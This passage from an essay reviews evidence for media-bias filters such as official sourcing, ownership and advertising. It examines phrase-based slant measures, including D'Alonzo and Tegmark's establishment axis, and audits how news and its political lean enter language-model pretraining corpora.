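In 1990 Bennett called it well established that American media get most of their daily news from government officials, and scholars were already debating what this means. In a table from the University of Oregon course notes *Introduction to US Politics*, governments made up 55 percent of the sources for front-page stories. The figure was 54 percent for stories by New York Times and Washington Post staff, 48 percent for local papers and 60 percent for wire services, whose copy many newspapers reprint. Local papers relied about equally on federal, state and local officials, while federal officials supplied 32 percent of the sources in the Times and Post.

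Local news is similar. In a study of Baltimore's media, the Pew Research Center found that more than six in ten stories came from government officials, and most of the rest came from interest groups. It also found that the first reports of an event often copied press releases word for word without attribution. This copying is the most direct evidence for the sourcing filter, because it shows official text entering the news. In a language model's training data, the copied passages would look like a reporter's own account.

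*Don't quote me on that* (2021) uses software to sort the sources in news articles by type. It finds that academic and informational sources are the most common, followed by government representatives and government decision-makers, with victims and witnesses near the bottom. The share of decision-makers falls from one of the largest to one of the smallest between 1999 and 2002, which the paper interprets as a sharp change in how far the press holds government to account. Such a sudden fall looks suspicious, and a change in the articles or in how the software classified sources might explain it just as well. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a percentage from the 1980s has stayed the same.

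Herman and Chomsky argue that reporters rely on officials because getting news from them is cheap. Embedded tweets offer a rough check on this, since a nurse's tweet costs a website no more to embed than a senator's. *Embedding Elites* (2024) finds that news articles embedded tweets from elites more often than any other kind. In the 115 articles that used tweets for elite opinion, 73 percent of the elites were politicians and 19 percent were Hollywood celebrities. So cost probably isn't the only reason for relying on politicians, and another may be that journalists and readers think what politicians say is news.

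We can't tell from these counts how much official sourcing there ought to be. A story about a budget vote has to quote legislators, and a reporter may quote a general's claim to contradict it. There is very good evidence that journalists rely on officials, but the evidence that this changes what readers learn is mostly indirect, because nobody in these studies cut off newspapers' access to official statements to see what they would print instead.

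### Owners

Ownership is easier to study, because newspapers have different owners and sometimes change hands. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) scored 433 American dailies for 2005 by how closely their news pages matched the language of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Among papers in the same state, the politics of potential readers explained 22 percent of the variance in slant. Ownership explained 4 percent, with a standard error slightly larger than that, so the real figure could be zero. Donations to political parties by a paper's owners and executives didn't predict its slant either.

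To check whether newspapers shape their readers' politics rather than the other way round, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from how often people there went to church, which a local newspaper is unlikely to affect. They still found a relationship between an area's politics and its newspapers' slant. They also estimated that a paper would lose about 18 percent of its variable profit (revenue minus the costs that change with output) by moving one standard deviation away from the slant that suited its readers best, so an owner would have to give up profit to impose a party line.

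This is a serious problem for the view that owners dictate the partisan slant of American newspapers, but much less of one for the propaganda model. If every owner pushed its newspaper five points towards deference to business, the differences between papers would stay the same and ownership would explain none of the variance. Gentzkow and Shapiro did look for a shared push, by comparing the average paper's slant (0.473) with the slant that would have made it the most money (0.460), and found little. But they could only look for a push towards one party. Their analysis of owners also leaves out the national papers that are most important to a study of elite consensus (the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, USA Today and the Christian Science Monitor), because these papers have no clear local market.

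Gentzkow and Shapiro accept that owners may have more influence where their own money is at stake. They cite Gilens and Hertzman, who found that newspapers covered the Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. The Senate passed that law by 91 votes to 5, so this is probably the closest that research on ownership comes to demonstrating elite-consensus bias, although the finding is a correlation from a single law.

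Television provides a better test of cause and effect. In September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, a conservative company that already owned many local stations, bought 14 more from Bonten Media Group. Ten of them had their own news programmes. Transcripts from before and after the sale allow a comparison with other stations in the same cities, which covered the same events for similar audiences. Relative to those competitors, the stations Sinclair bought increased the share of airtime for national politics by about three percentage points, roughly a quarter of the typical station's level, and cut the share for local politics by about one and a half points. The language of their political coverage also moved to the right by about one standard deviation, measured across local stations.

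Sinclair doesn't seem to have been giving viewers what they wanted. The stations it bought lost about 600 households per programme, a drop small enough to be chance, and the figures rule out a gain of more than about 700. The data cover only a few months, so they can't show the long-term effect. Politics wasn't the company's only likely motive. Its stations also spent more time on Donald Trump's scandals, and a national segment costs much less per station when a company can show it on all of them. Purchases by other conglomerates have also changed the amount of local news, with some buyers increasing it and others cutting it.

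These results conflict with Gentzkow and Shapiro's less than they appear to. Most newspaper owners in 2005 may have followed their readers while a few acted on strong views of their own. The average influence of owners would then be small even though Sinclair's was large. Local television news also covers weather, sport and crime, so viewers who dislike its politics may keep watching. There is causal evidence that owners influence coverage, but only its partisan slant and its balance of local and national news. Sinclair's purchase doesn't show that corporate owners in general make news defer to a view that both parties share.

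### Advertisers

Car recalls are a good test of advertisers' influence because readers want to know if their cars are unsafe, while manufacturers would prefer less coverage. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) compared car companies' advertising in American newspapers with coverage of their safety recalls from 2000 to 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

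The study is fairly strong evidence that advertisers affect coverage of themselves. The advertisements weren't assigned at random, so something else could be responsible. But a manufacturer probably advertises most where many people drive its cars, and those readers have the most reason to want news of a recall, so the most obvious alternative explanation would lead newspapers to cover their advertisers' recalls more. Herman and Chomsky's claim that advertisers also make newspapers kinder to business in general needs separate evidence, because no single carmaker gains much from favourable coverage of capitalism.

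Governments also advertise in newspapers. *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (Di Tella and Franceschelli, 2011) measured how much front-page space Argentina's four main newspapers gave to government corruption from 1998 to 2007. When monthly government advertising rose by one standard deviation, corruption coverage fell by 0.23 of a front page per month. The correlation is consistent with two explanations: the advertising money may have led newspapers to cover corruption less, or the government may have rewarded newspapers that were already friendly.

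A government that withdraws its advertising after a hostile story is also producing flak, and this correlation comes about as close to measuring flak as any of these studies does. The best causal evidence for the dominant-ideology filter comes from the role-playing experiment by AlShebli and colleagues, in which people favoured the victims of a country they had only just heard of.

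## Measuring slant from word choice: from party language to an establishment axis

Gentzkow and Shapiro's result on newspaper owners depends on their measure of slant, which compares the language of newspapers with that of members of Congress. This comparison is popular because researchers can use politicians' votes to place them on a left-right scale. They can then give a newspaper the same position as a politician who uses similar language.

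In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Groseclose and Milyo counted how often 20 news outlets cited various think tanks and policy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. If the New York Times cites one think tank twice as often as another, the method estimates the voting-record score of a politician who does the same and gives the Times that score. Every outlet except the Washington Times and one Fox News programme scored to the left of the average member of Congress.

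Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, objects that reporters and politicians cite think tanks for different reasons. A reporter might call a liberal group's budget analysts for their expertise, while the conservative Heritage Foundation puts much of its effort into influencing legislators. Either would make the press look more liberal than it is. According to VoxEU, a website where economists discuss research, John Gasper also found that the finding of liberal bias essentially disappears without the citations of a single group, the National Taxpayers Union.

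The benchmark is a bigger problem for studying elite consensus, because this method counts a newspaper as unbiased if it cites groups the way a centrist in Congress would. Groseclose and Milyo accept that if moderates in Congress began citing liberal groups more often, a newspaper would have to do the same to remain unbiased. Nyhan replies that "the center has no monopoly on truth". Bennett found that newspapers index their range of views to the debate among officials, and this method more or less defines that practice as fair.

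### From speeches in Congress to a newspaper's score

Gentzkow and Shapiro used ordinary phrases instead of think tanks to measure slant. They first counted how often each party used two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of debates in Congress. For the federal tax on what people leave when they die, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

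They then dropped phrases that hardly ever appear in newspaper headlines, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and some extremely common ones. For each remaining phrase they calculated

χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

where R and D are the two parties' uses of the phrase, and R′ and D′ are their uses of all other phrases of the same length. A simple ratio of R to D would favour phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat said at all. This statistic favours phrases with a large gap and enough uses to make chance an unlikely explanation. They kept the 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases with the highest values.

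The next step was to fit a straight line for each phrase across all the politicians. The line predicts f, the phrase's share of a politician's uses of the 1,000 phrases, from the politician's ideology, y. (They measured ideology by the share of the politician's constituents who voted for George W. Bush in 2004, out of those who voted for Bush or John Kerry.) Each line has an intercept, a, and a slope, b, which is positive if politicians from more Republican areas use the phrase more. A newspaper's score is the value of y that best fits its own phrase shares:

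slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

Suppose "death tax" and "estate tax" were the only phrases on the list, and, using invented figures, "death tax" made up 20 percent of a politician's uses where Bush got 30 percent of the vote and 80 percent where he got 70 percent. The slope for "death tax" is then (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.5, and the intercept is −0.25. For "estate tax" they are −1.5 and 1.25. In 2005, the Washington Times actually used "estate tax" 1.3 times as often as "death tax", which makes the shares 0.565 and 0.435. Its slant would be [1.5 × (0.435 + 0.25) − 1.5 × (0.565 − 1.25)] / (1.5² + 1.5²), or about 0.46, so it uses the two phrases in about the same proportion as a politician from a place where Bush got 46 percent. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often and would score 0.21.

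Even with 1,000 phrases, the scores are noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to politicians, the scores correlated with the politicians' ideology at 0.61. Squaring that gives 0.37, so about 63 percent of the variation in the scores is noise, and perhaps a similar share among newspapers. For newspapers, the scores correlated at 0.40 with ratings by users of a media directory. Nyhan compared them with the think-tank scores for the six outlets that both methods covered and found a correlation of 0.36. Dropping the Wall Street Journal raises it to 0.94, while dropping the Washington Times instead changes it to −0.90. Six outlets are too few to establish whether the two methods agree, though Nyhan considers phrases the better starting point.

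A newspaper's phrase counts can also reflect the subjects it covers rather than its politics. The Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often printed "African American", which Democrats in Congress say more than Republicans do. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the newspaper. "Oil companies" and "credit card companies" are also among the most Democratic phrases, so a newspaper that investigated lenders would probably score further left even if it had no preference between the parties.

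The researcher David Rozado has since used congressional phrases to score language models. But like the simpler weight (R − D) / (R + D), χ² is zero for any phrase that both parties use equally, so these phrases can't show what the parties agree on. Gentzkow and Shapiro say their index compares newspapers with one another, not with a standard of "true" or "unbiased" reporting.

### Letting the outlets define the scale

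D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2022), in *Machine-learning media bias*, built their scale from differences between news outlets, without using politicians as a reference. They looked for the phrases that best predict which outlet published an article. They downloaded 3,078,624 articles from 2019 and 2020, published by 100 outlets chosen to include the largest American newspapers and a wide range of political views. After software sorted the articles by topic, they analysed 779,174 of them.

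For each topic they made a table of counts, with a row for every phrase and a column for every outlet. In an invented example with two phrases and three outlets, A and B are mainstream outlets and C is a critical one.

| Phrase | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "defense industry" | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| "military industrial complex" | 10 | 10 | 70 |

The real tables started with the 100,000 most common phrases in a topic, and D’Alonzo and Tegmark ranked these by an information score:

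score = Σ P(phrase, outlet) × log₂ [P(phrase, outlet) / (P(phrase) × P(outlet))]

The sum runs over the outlets. P(phrase, outlet) is one cell's share of all the counts in the table, P(phrase) is its row's share, and P(outlet) is its column's share. The fraction inside the logarithm compares how often an outlet uses a phrase with how often it would if all outlets used that phrase at the same rate.

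In the example, "military industrial complex" makes up 90 of the 300 counts, and each outlet supplies a third of the total. If the outlets used the two phrases in the same proportions, each cell in that row would hold 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 of the counts. The actual shares are 0.033 for A, 0.033 for B and 0.233 for C, so the phrase's score is 2 × 0.033 × log₂(0.33) + 0.233 × log₂(2.33), or about 0.18 bits. "Defense industry" scores about 0.10. The unrounded scores add up to about 0.27 bits, which is the average amount of information that one use of either phrase gives about which outlet it came from.

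A phrase can score high for reasons unrelated to politics. *Squawk Box*, for example, identifies CNBC's articles very well because it is the name of a CNBC programme. D'Alonzo and Tegmark therefore deleted any phrase with more than 90 percent of its uses in one outlet, along with the names of newspapers and journalists. They also removed fragments of longer phrases, such as "tear", which came from "tear gas" 87 percent of the time. They then reviewed the top 1,000 remaining phrases for each topic by hand.

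The next step is to find the pattern in the table. D’Alonzo and Tegmark treat each count as partly random. If a phrase's expected count in an outlet is M, the chance of seeing exactly k uses follows the Poisson distribution, e^(−M) × M^k / k!. They then model the expected count as

M = exp(w₁U₁V₁ + w₂U₂V₂ + w₃U₃V₃)

Every phrase gets three numbers (the Us), every outlet gets three (the Vs), and the ws set the strength of each component. When a phrase and an outlet have numbers with the same sign, the model expects the outlet to use the phrase more. A computer adjusts all these numbers until the observed counts are as probable as possible. (They also tried a version without the exponential, in which any negative prediction becomes zero, and kept whichever fitted better.)

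This is a variation on singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that minimises squared errors. SVD can predict negative counts, and it treats a miss of 10 the same whether the expected count is 5 or 5,000. Under the Poisson model, chance alone typically moves a count by the square root of its expected value M. That is about 2 when M is 5 and 71 when M is 5,000, so a miss of 10 matters only when M is 5.

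The first component mostly reflects how common each phrase is and how much each outlet publishes. In the example, it would predict about 70 uses of "defense industry" and 30 of "military industrial complex" in every outlet, but C's counts are the reverse. The next component can account for this difference by giving C and "military industrial complex" numbers of one sign, and A, B and "defense industry" numbers of the opposite sign. An outlet's number on this component is its position on an axis.

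### The second axis

On many topics, the main component separated left-wing outlets from right-wing ones. In articles about Black Lives Matter, for example, PJ Media, a right-wing site, used the word "riots" about 60 times as often per article as the New York Times. An outlet's position on the main component for Black Lives Matter correlated at 0.90 with its position on the one for abortion, although the two subjects have little to do with each other.

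Military spending was different. CNN ended up right beside Fox News and the conservative National Review. The second component instead separated large mainstream outlets from smaller outlets that often challenge governments and corporations. D’Alonzo and Tegmark call this establishment bias, and give the average number of uses per article for a few phrases:

| Phrase | Canary | American Conservative | Fox News | CNN |
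|---|---|---|---|---|
| "militarism" | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "military industrial complex" | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "defense spending" | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| "military aid" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The Canary is a left-wing British site and the American Conservative is a conservative one, yet both write about the military industrial complex while Fox and CNN don't. A left-right scale would miss this similarity. But the Canary's figures come from very little text. The margin of error on its 0.92 is 0.16, which, if it is an ordinary counting error, implies about 33 uses in about 36 articles. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because a writer who uses the term once in an essay is likely to use it again. The American Conservative also used "defense spending" slightly more often than CNN did, so a critical outlet doesn't have to avoid the standard vocabulary.

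Outlets' positions on military spending correlated at 0.90 with their positions on Venezuela. In writing about Venezuela, critical outlets used "imperialism" and "regime change", while mainstream outlets preferred "socialism" and "interim president", the title that the Trump and Biden administrations accepted for the opposition leader Juan Guaidó. Critical outlets wrote of a "war on Yemen", which implies that someone is waging it, while mainstream outlets wrote of a "humanitarian crisis", which doesn't. Mainstream outlets were also more likely to describe police shootings in the passive voice, as in "was shot dead". These differences resemble Herman and Chomsky's prediction that news outlets will say less about who is responsible when it is the United States or an ally.

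The correlations with military spending were 0.84 for public finance, 0.76 for human rights, 0.75 for both nuclear weapons and Yemen, and 0.61 for police. Some of these are weaker evidence than they seem. D'Alonzo and Tegmark list the same number of articles, 45,802, for military spending and nuclear weapons, so they probably drew both from one set. An outlet's general style in that set would then affect its position on both topics. Venezuela has its own 17,142 articles, so its correlation is better evidence that the axis extends beyond a single subject.

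D'Alonzo and Tegmark had chosen military spending themselves, so they also looked for groups of topics automatically. They took two components for each of 28 topics and calculated the correlation between every pair, producing a 56-by-56 table. A high correlation means that two components arrange the outlets in a similar way. They then used spectral clustering, which finds groups through the table's eigenvectors, the patterns that account for most of its structure. The first two gave each component a pair of coordinates. After they rotated the plot by 45 degrees, the components separated into two groups, one near each axis. They interpreted one group as left-right topics and the other as establishment topics.

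An outlet's position on the final map is a weighted average of its positions across topics. Topics closer to an axis get more weight on that axis, and so do positions with smaller margins of error. The averages hide some variation. The American Conservative is on the right on abortion and immigration but on the left on foreign intervention, so it ends up near the middle.

D'Alonzo and Tegmark then checked the map against published ratings of 44 outlets. The raters had classed 17 of these as critical of the establishment, so D'Alonzo and Tegmark gave the same label to the 17 lowest outlets on their own axis. The two sets of labels matched for 42 of the 44 outlets (95 percent), and the labels for left and right matched for 40 (91 percent). Both results are strong, since random orderings would have matched for about 53 percent of outlets on the establishment axis and 60 percent on left and right.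 The establishment axis therefore matches how the raters sorted outlets, but the raters may not have been sorting them by their attitude to power.

### What happens without critical outlets

Without C, the example has only A and B, which each use "defense industry" 90 times and "military industrial complex" 10 times. Every cell then contains the share it would if the outlets wrote alike, so each fraction inside the logarithm is 1, its logarithm is 0, and both phrases have an information score of zero. The scores also fall to zero if C stays but uses the two phrases in the same proportions as A and B. In both cases, the axis that made A and B look pro-establishment disappears even though their wording hasn't changed.

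The method's deepest limit is that it detects only differences between outlets. If all 100 outlets gave "national security" the same share of their phrases, the phrase would score zero, however many assumptions were built into it. An unspoken premise that every outlet shares is even harder to find, since it may not have a phrase of its own. In Hallin's terms, the method can reveal the sphere of consensus only by comparing it with outlets that journalists usually put in the sphere of deviance. D'Alonzo and Tegmark describe the map as having "no human input regarding what constitutes bias". That fairly describes how they positioned the outlets, but people chose which outlets to include, and without those critical of the establishment, the method would not have found an establishment axis.

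One critical outlet may not be enough either. In the example, C supplies 78 percent of the uses of "military industrial complex", so the phrase survives the rule that deletes phrases specific to a single outlet. If A and B stopped using it entirely, C would supply all of its uses, and the rule would delete the phrase just when the outlets disagreed most.

The zero point of the axis also depends on which outlets are in the sample. D'Alonzo and Tegmark rescale the positions on each topic to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose 80 mainstream outlets are at 0.5 and 20 critical outlets are at −2, which meets both conditions. If the researchers add 20 more critical outlets at −2 and rescale, the mainstream ones move to about 0.71 without publishing anything different. A score of zero is therefore the average for the sampled outlets, and anyone who places a language model's text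 on the axis shouldn't read a zero as neutral.

### Quotations, mockery and missing stories

D'Alonzo and Tegmark deleted all direct quotations, and every phrase containing "said" or "told", to measure journalists' wording rather than that of the people they interviewed. This is reasonable for finding loaded language, but it also removes many traces of sourcing, which is the easiest of the five filters to detect in text. An article quoting five generals could then look the same as one quoting five peace campaigners. Press-release text that a reporter copied without attribution would remain, because it has no quotation marks around it.

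*QUOTUS* (2015) maps outlets using only their choice of which quotations to publish. Its first dimension runs from independent outlets to mainstream ones, and its second separates conservative outlets from liberal ones. The deleted quotations therefore contain a good deal of what an establishment axis is supposed to measure. The result also supports D'Alonzo and Tegmark's findings, because a different kind of data produced much the same two dimensions.

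Counting phrases can't distinguish praise from mockery. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, appears on the right of the map because it often uses the word "socialism" approvingly and right-wing outlets often use it as an insult. D'Alonzo and Tegmark call the right-wing outlets' habit "nutpicking", which means holding up an opponent's silliest-sounding statements as typical. They suspect it also explains some other odd placements. Breitbart is further right than Fox in the published ratings but nearer the centre on their map. They suggest this is because it often mentions "defund the police", which moves it towards left-wing outlets that support the idea.

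That explanation doesn't fit their own figures very well. PJ Media used "defund the police" 0.22 times per article and Breitbart 0.19 times, compared with 0.04 in the Washington Post and 0.02 in the New York Times, so the phrase ought to move Breitbart to the right. They also use the phrase to explain why Counterpunch, a left-wing site that used it 0.10 times per article, appears too far to the right. It is hard to see how one phrase could move Breitbart left and Counterpunch right. Other outlets may have used it differently, but the example shows how hard it is to explain an outlet's position on the map after the fact.

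Groseclose and Milyo partly avoided this problem by reading each citation and excluding those where a speaker or reporter mentioned a think tank only to criticise it. Doing the same for hundreds of thousands of articles would have required a huge number of readers in 2022. The problem matters for language models because a chatbot could mention the military industrial complex only to dismiss it as a conspiracy theory, and a phrase counter would score the answer as critical of the establishment.

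The hand screening gave D'Alonzo and Tegmark some freedom over which phrases to keep. They removed phrases that were too vague or irrelevant to the topic, such as "social media", which often came from invitations to follow an outlet online. About a dozen cases were close calls. They published their phrase lists and tables of counts, so others can check their choices, and they tried several thresholds for removing fragments. But they don't report having a second person repeat the screening to see if the map changed. Their screening choices probably can't explain a correlation of 0.90, but they could easily shift an individual outlet's position on the map.

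I worry more about genre. Gentzkow and Shapiro left out opinion pieces whenever they could. D'Alonzo and Tegmark describe in detail how they cleaned their text but don't mention doing this. Small critical outlets tend to publish essays and commentary, while large ones publish a lot of straight reporting, and words like "militarism" and "imperialism" are more typical of essays. If the axis partly separates essays from reports, it would still produce high correlations between topics, because an outlet that publishes essays about the Pentagon probably also publishes essays about Venezuela. Researchers could check this by analyzing opinion pieces and news reports separately.

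Wording is also only one form of bias. In *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, Rönnback, Emmery and Brighton (2025) point out that most earlier studies ignored bias by omission, where an outlet avoids a topic or event altogether. Their system combines several forms of bias to estimate the political leaning of hundreds of thousands of websites. D'Alonzo and Tegmark compared outlets within topics, so an outlet that never covered Yemen would contribute nothing to the Yemen results.

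Newer tools can take context into account. The University of Pennsylvania's Media Bias Detector uses GPT, OpenAI's language model, to code whole articles, so it could in principle detect mockery. But its measure of political lean still runs from Democrat to Republican. GPT also tends to code stories about reproductive rights as Democratic because it associates the subject with Democratic voters, even if the article mentions neither party. Taking context into account doesn't help much with measuring elite consensus if researchers still use these tools to measure party lean.

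### Who decided which outlets are critical?

The method produces an unnamed axis, which D’Alonzo and Tegmark named by comparing it with existing ratings of how far each outlet "normally accepts or challenges claims by powerful entities". They took these ratings from Wikipedia's lists of left, libertarian and right alternative media, and from the Media Navigator, a chart by the website Swiss Policy Research.

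Swiss Policy Research is a poor authority. Its anonymous authors describe themselves as independent academics. Christoph Neuberger, a professor at the Free University of Berlin, has called its content pseudoscientific. In 2021 the site was still recommending hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin for COVID-19, although there was no clear evidence that either worked. Writers who distrust mainstream institutions this much might well exaggerate how obedient mainstream outlets are and how independent their critics are.

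The latest edition, Swiss Policy Research's *The Media Navigator (2026)* (2026), sorts 72 outlets into eight groups. It puts CNN, the New York Times and Wikipedia in the "liberal establishment", although its ratings rely partly on Wikipedia. The chart draws on outlets' ownership and funding as well as their coverage. That would be a problem for anyone using these labels to test the propaganda model, because the measure of slant would already include its supposed causes.

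Each project has also been used to support the other. Swiss Policy Research says Tegmark's algorithm "confirmed" that political stance and establishment bias are the two most important dimensions of media bias, but D'Alonzo and Tegmark used Swiss Policy Research's chart to interpret the second dimension. The reasoning is only partly circular, because they didn't use the chart's ratings to position the outlets. People with strange views about vaccines or viruses may also still know which websites count as alternative. The phrase counts reproduce the chart's division almost perfectly, which is real evidence that the two groups of outlets write differently, but they can't show that one group challenges powerful institutions and the other accepts what those institutions say.

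Even the meaning of "establishment" is uncertain. Improve the News, a news site from Tegmark's group that lets readers choose their sources with sliders, describes its establishment scale as a measure of "how close they are to power", but also as a measure of whether a source accepts or challenges powerful entities. These two criteria can give different results. A newspaper with excellent government contacts might use them to expose a minister, while a tiny website might challenge everything Washington says but repeat Moscow's claims unquestioningly. The Wikipedia lists add a third criterion, since an outlet can be alternative simply because it is small or outside the mainstream.

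Better labels would come from the articles themselves. Coders who couldn't see which outlet had published an article could record each claim by a government or large company, and whether the article repeated, checked or disputed it. They should also record whether any challenge was well supported. Until someone does this, a low score on the axis means that an outlet writes like the outlets people call alternative, not that it is right about the establishment.

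## Audits of training data: which news gets in and what is filtered out

For most pretraining corpora, developers start from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages that a foundation has been building since 2008, and use software to decide which pages to keep. They don't choose the news outlets, unlike D'Alonzo and Tegmark, who chose the outlets on their map. A newspaper's slant can reach a model directly only if the archive contains its articles and the software keeps them.

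### How much news is there?

Some early corpora contained a lot of mainstream news. OpenWebText, an open copy of the data behind OpenAI's GPT-2, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters supplied 6.4 percent of its documents, although the corpus drew on 311,000 sites. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the largest source in C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, was Google's patent site, but news sites such as the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera were also among the largest. C4 also had 58,394 pages from American military websites, so a model can learn the Pentagon's position directly from the military as well as from news coverage.

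The share of news is smaller in newer corpora. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues matched sampled documents to 94 of the most visited American news outlets. These outlets supplied about 1.6 percent of RefinedWeb, the corpus behind Falcon 2, and 1.3 percent of Dolma 3, the public corpus that the Allen Institute for AI used as the main pretraining data for Olmo 3. The paper is unclear about whether these figures count all the outlets' articles or only those that a classifier found politically slanted, in which case the full share is larger.

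State and public broadcasters add a little more. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl, for outlets that governments own, fund or control, from the BBC to Russia's RT. These outlets made up 0.19 percent of FineWeb's pages in 2025.

| Corpus | Sources counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Five large British and American outlets | 6.4% |
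| RefinedWeb | 94 popular American outlets | 1.6% |
| Dolma 3 (most of Olmo 3's pretraining) | The same 94 | 1.3% |
| Dolmino 3 (a later, more selective stage) | The same 94 | 0.1% |
| FineWeb, 2025 | State and public media worldwide | 0.2% |

One percent of Dolma 3 is roughly 40 million documents, about ten times as many as Wikipedia contributes. News's share of all documents is also the wrong figure for this question, because most documents have nothing to do with politics. In a corpus of a million documents, for example, 13,000 might come from news outlets. If 400 of these discuss the war in Yemen and only 200 other documents do, news supplies two thirds of the documents about that war. Li and colleagues accept that a count based on news alone would be more appropriate, but they didn't make one.

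Outsiders can't make these counts for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the developers don't publish their training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) note in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that text derived from Common Crawl made up more than 80 percent of the corpora for GPT-3 and Llama, but those are old models. For current ones, outsiders don't know which outlets are included, how often the developer repeats each article, or how much news comes from private licences.

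### Wire stories and press releases

Common Crawl keeps a separate news archive, which held 1.357 billion articles from about 103,000 sites when *Infini-News* (2026) indexed it. The archive includes product announcements from Nike as well as news reports. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) examined six months of the archive and found that the ten largest sites supplied only 7.7 percent of the articles. But having many sites doesn't guarantee a wide range of views, since hundreds of them may print the same Associated Press story.

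None of these studies counts how many copies of a typical wire story end up in a corpus, but the methods developers use to remove duplicates give a rough idea. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, so a page that stays online can enter the corpus repeatedly. Li and colleagues found 118 million articles from state and public media in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, and estimate that removing repeats across the whole collection would leave 58 million, which means the average article appears about twice.

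The Allen Institute was stricter about removing copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on the model, describes removing every exact copy across all crawls, which cut the web pages from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. The developers then divided the remaining pages into 32 parts and removed near-copies, such as one article under two different site headers, only within each part. This left 9.8 billion pages.

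That detail could matter a good deal for wire stories. If 200 websites published the same wire story under their own headers, one newsletter published an article disputing it, and all the pages stayed online for ten crawls, an unfiltered corpus would contain 2,000 copies of the story and ten of the newsletter article. Removing near-copies within each crawl, as in FineWeb, would leave ten of each. Olmo 3's procedure would leave one copy of the newsletter article but about 32 of the wire story, if the story's 200 versions were scattered at random across the 32 parts. Real cases are messier, and later filtering would change these numbers, but the example shows that a procedure that is stricter overall can still favour widely reprinted text.

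Edited versions are harder to catch. FineWeb's method looks for documents that are at least 75 percent similar. A local paper that prints only the first half of a wire story shares about half its text with the original, so both versions would usually stay. (Olmo 3 has a further step that deletes long repeated passages, but it too works separately within parts of the corpus.)

Press releases raise a similar problem. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a classifier that sorts web pages into 24 formats, with separate categories for journalists' news articles and organisations' own announcements. The classifier can be used to measure how much of a corpus is openly promotional, but it wouldn't identify the unattributed copying from press releases that Pew found in Baltimore, because those pages look like journalism.

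### Left, right and "neutral"

Ceron and colleagues also made the most direct comparison between the politics of training data and of models. They used two language models to classify about 1.4 million documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The documents came from the pretraining corpora of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, an older open model, and from Olmo 3's post-training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining corpora and reached 6.29 in the example conversations and tasks from the start of Olmo 3's post-training.

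The real imbalance may be larger than measured. In a test on news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, and it classified many of the rest as neutral.

They then compared data and models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, a corpus got the score

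stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents supporting the policy and O the number opposing it. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 622 / 1,056, or 0.59. To score the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each model responded to 72 versions of every statement, 30 times each.

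The scores for data and models correlated at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 between Olmo 3's base model and Dolma 3, so post-training can't fully explain the pattern. For Pythia it was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

Models may take their politics from their training data, but these correlations can't show it because the corpora are too alike. Across the eight issues, the scores for RefinedWeb and Pythia's corpus, the Pile, correlate at 0.997. Falcon 2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, so its correlation with the Pile, which it didn't train on, must be at least about 0.84. A model can therefore match a corpus closely without having learned from it. Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim, and they say that changing the data might not change the model in proportion.

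The neutral category is a bigger problem for studying elite consensus. The classifier's instructions define neutral text as "balanced coverage without clear partisan lean", which would include both an article that repeated what both parties said about El Salvador and non-political text such as a cake recipe. Ceron and colleagues knew that the category combined centrist and non-political text, and they sorted 30,000 neutral documents into topics to check what it contained. Most were plainly non-political, with large groups for casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic.

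But the neutral category is so big that a small part of it can matter. One group of 658 documents, labeled "Government and Elections", had "said", "president" and "news" among its most typical words. That group is 2.2 percent of the neutral sample, whereas right-leaning documents make up between 1.4 and 2.2 percent of the pretraining corpora. The corpora may therefore contain about as much "neutral" text about government as right-leaning text of every kind. This comparison is loose because a third of the neutral sample came from post-training data. The topic label also doesn't show whether the documents accept or challenge official claims, so someone would have to read them or code them for this.

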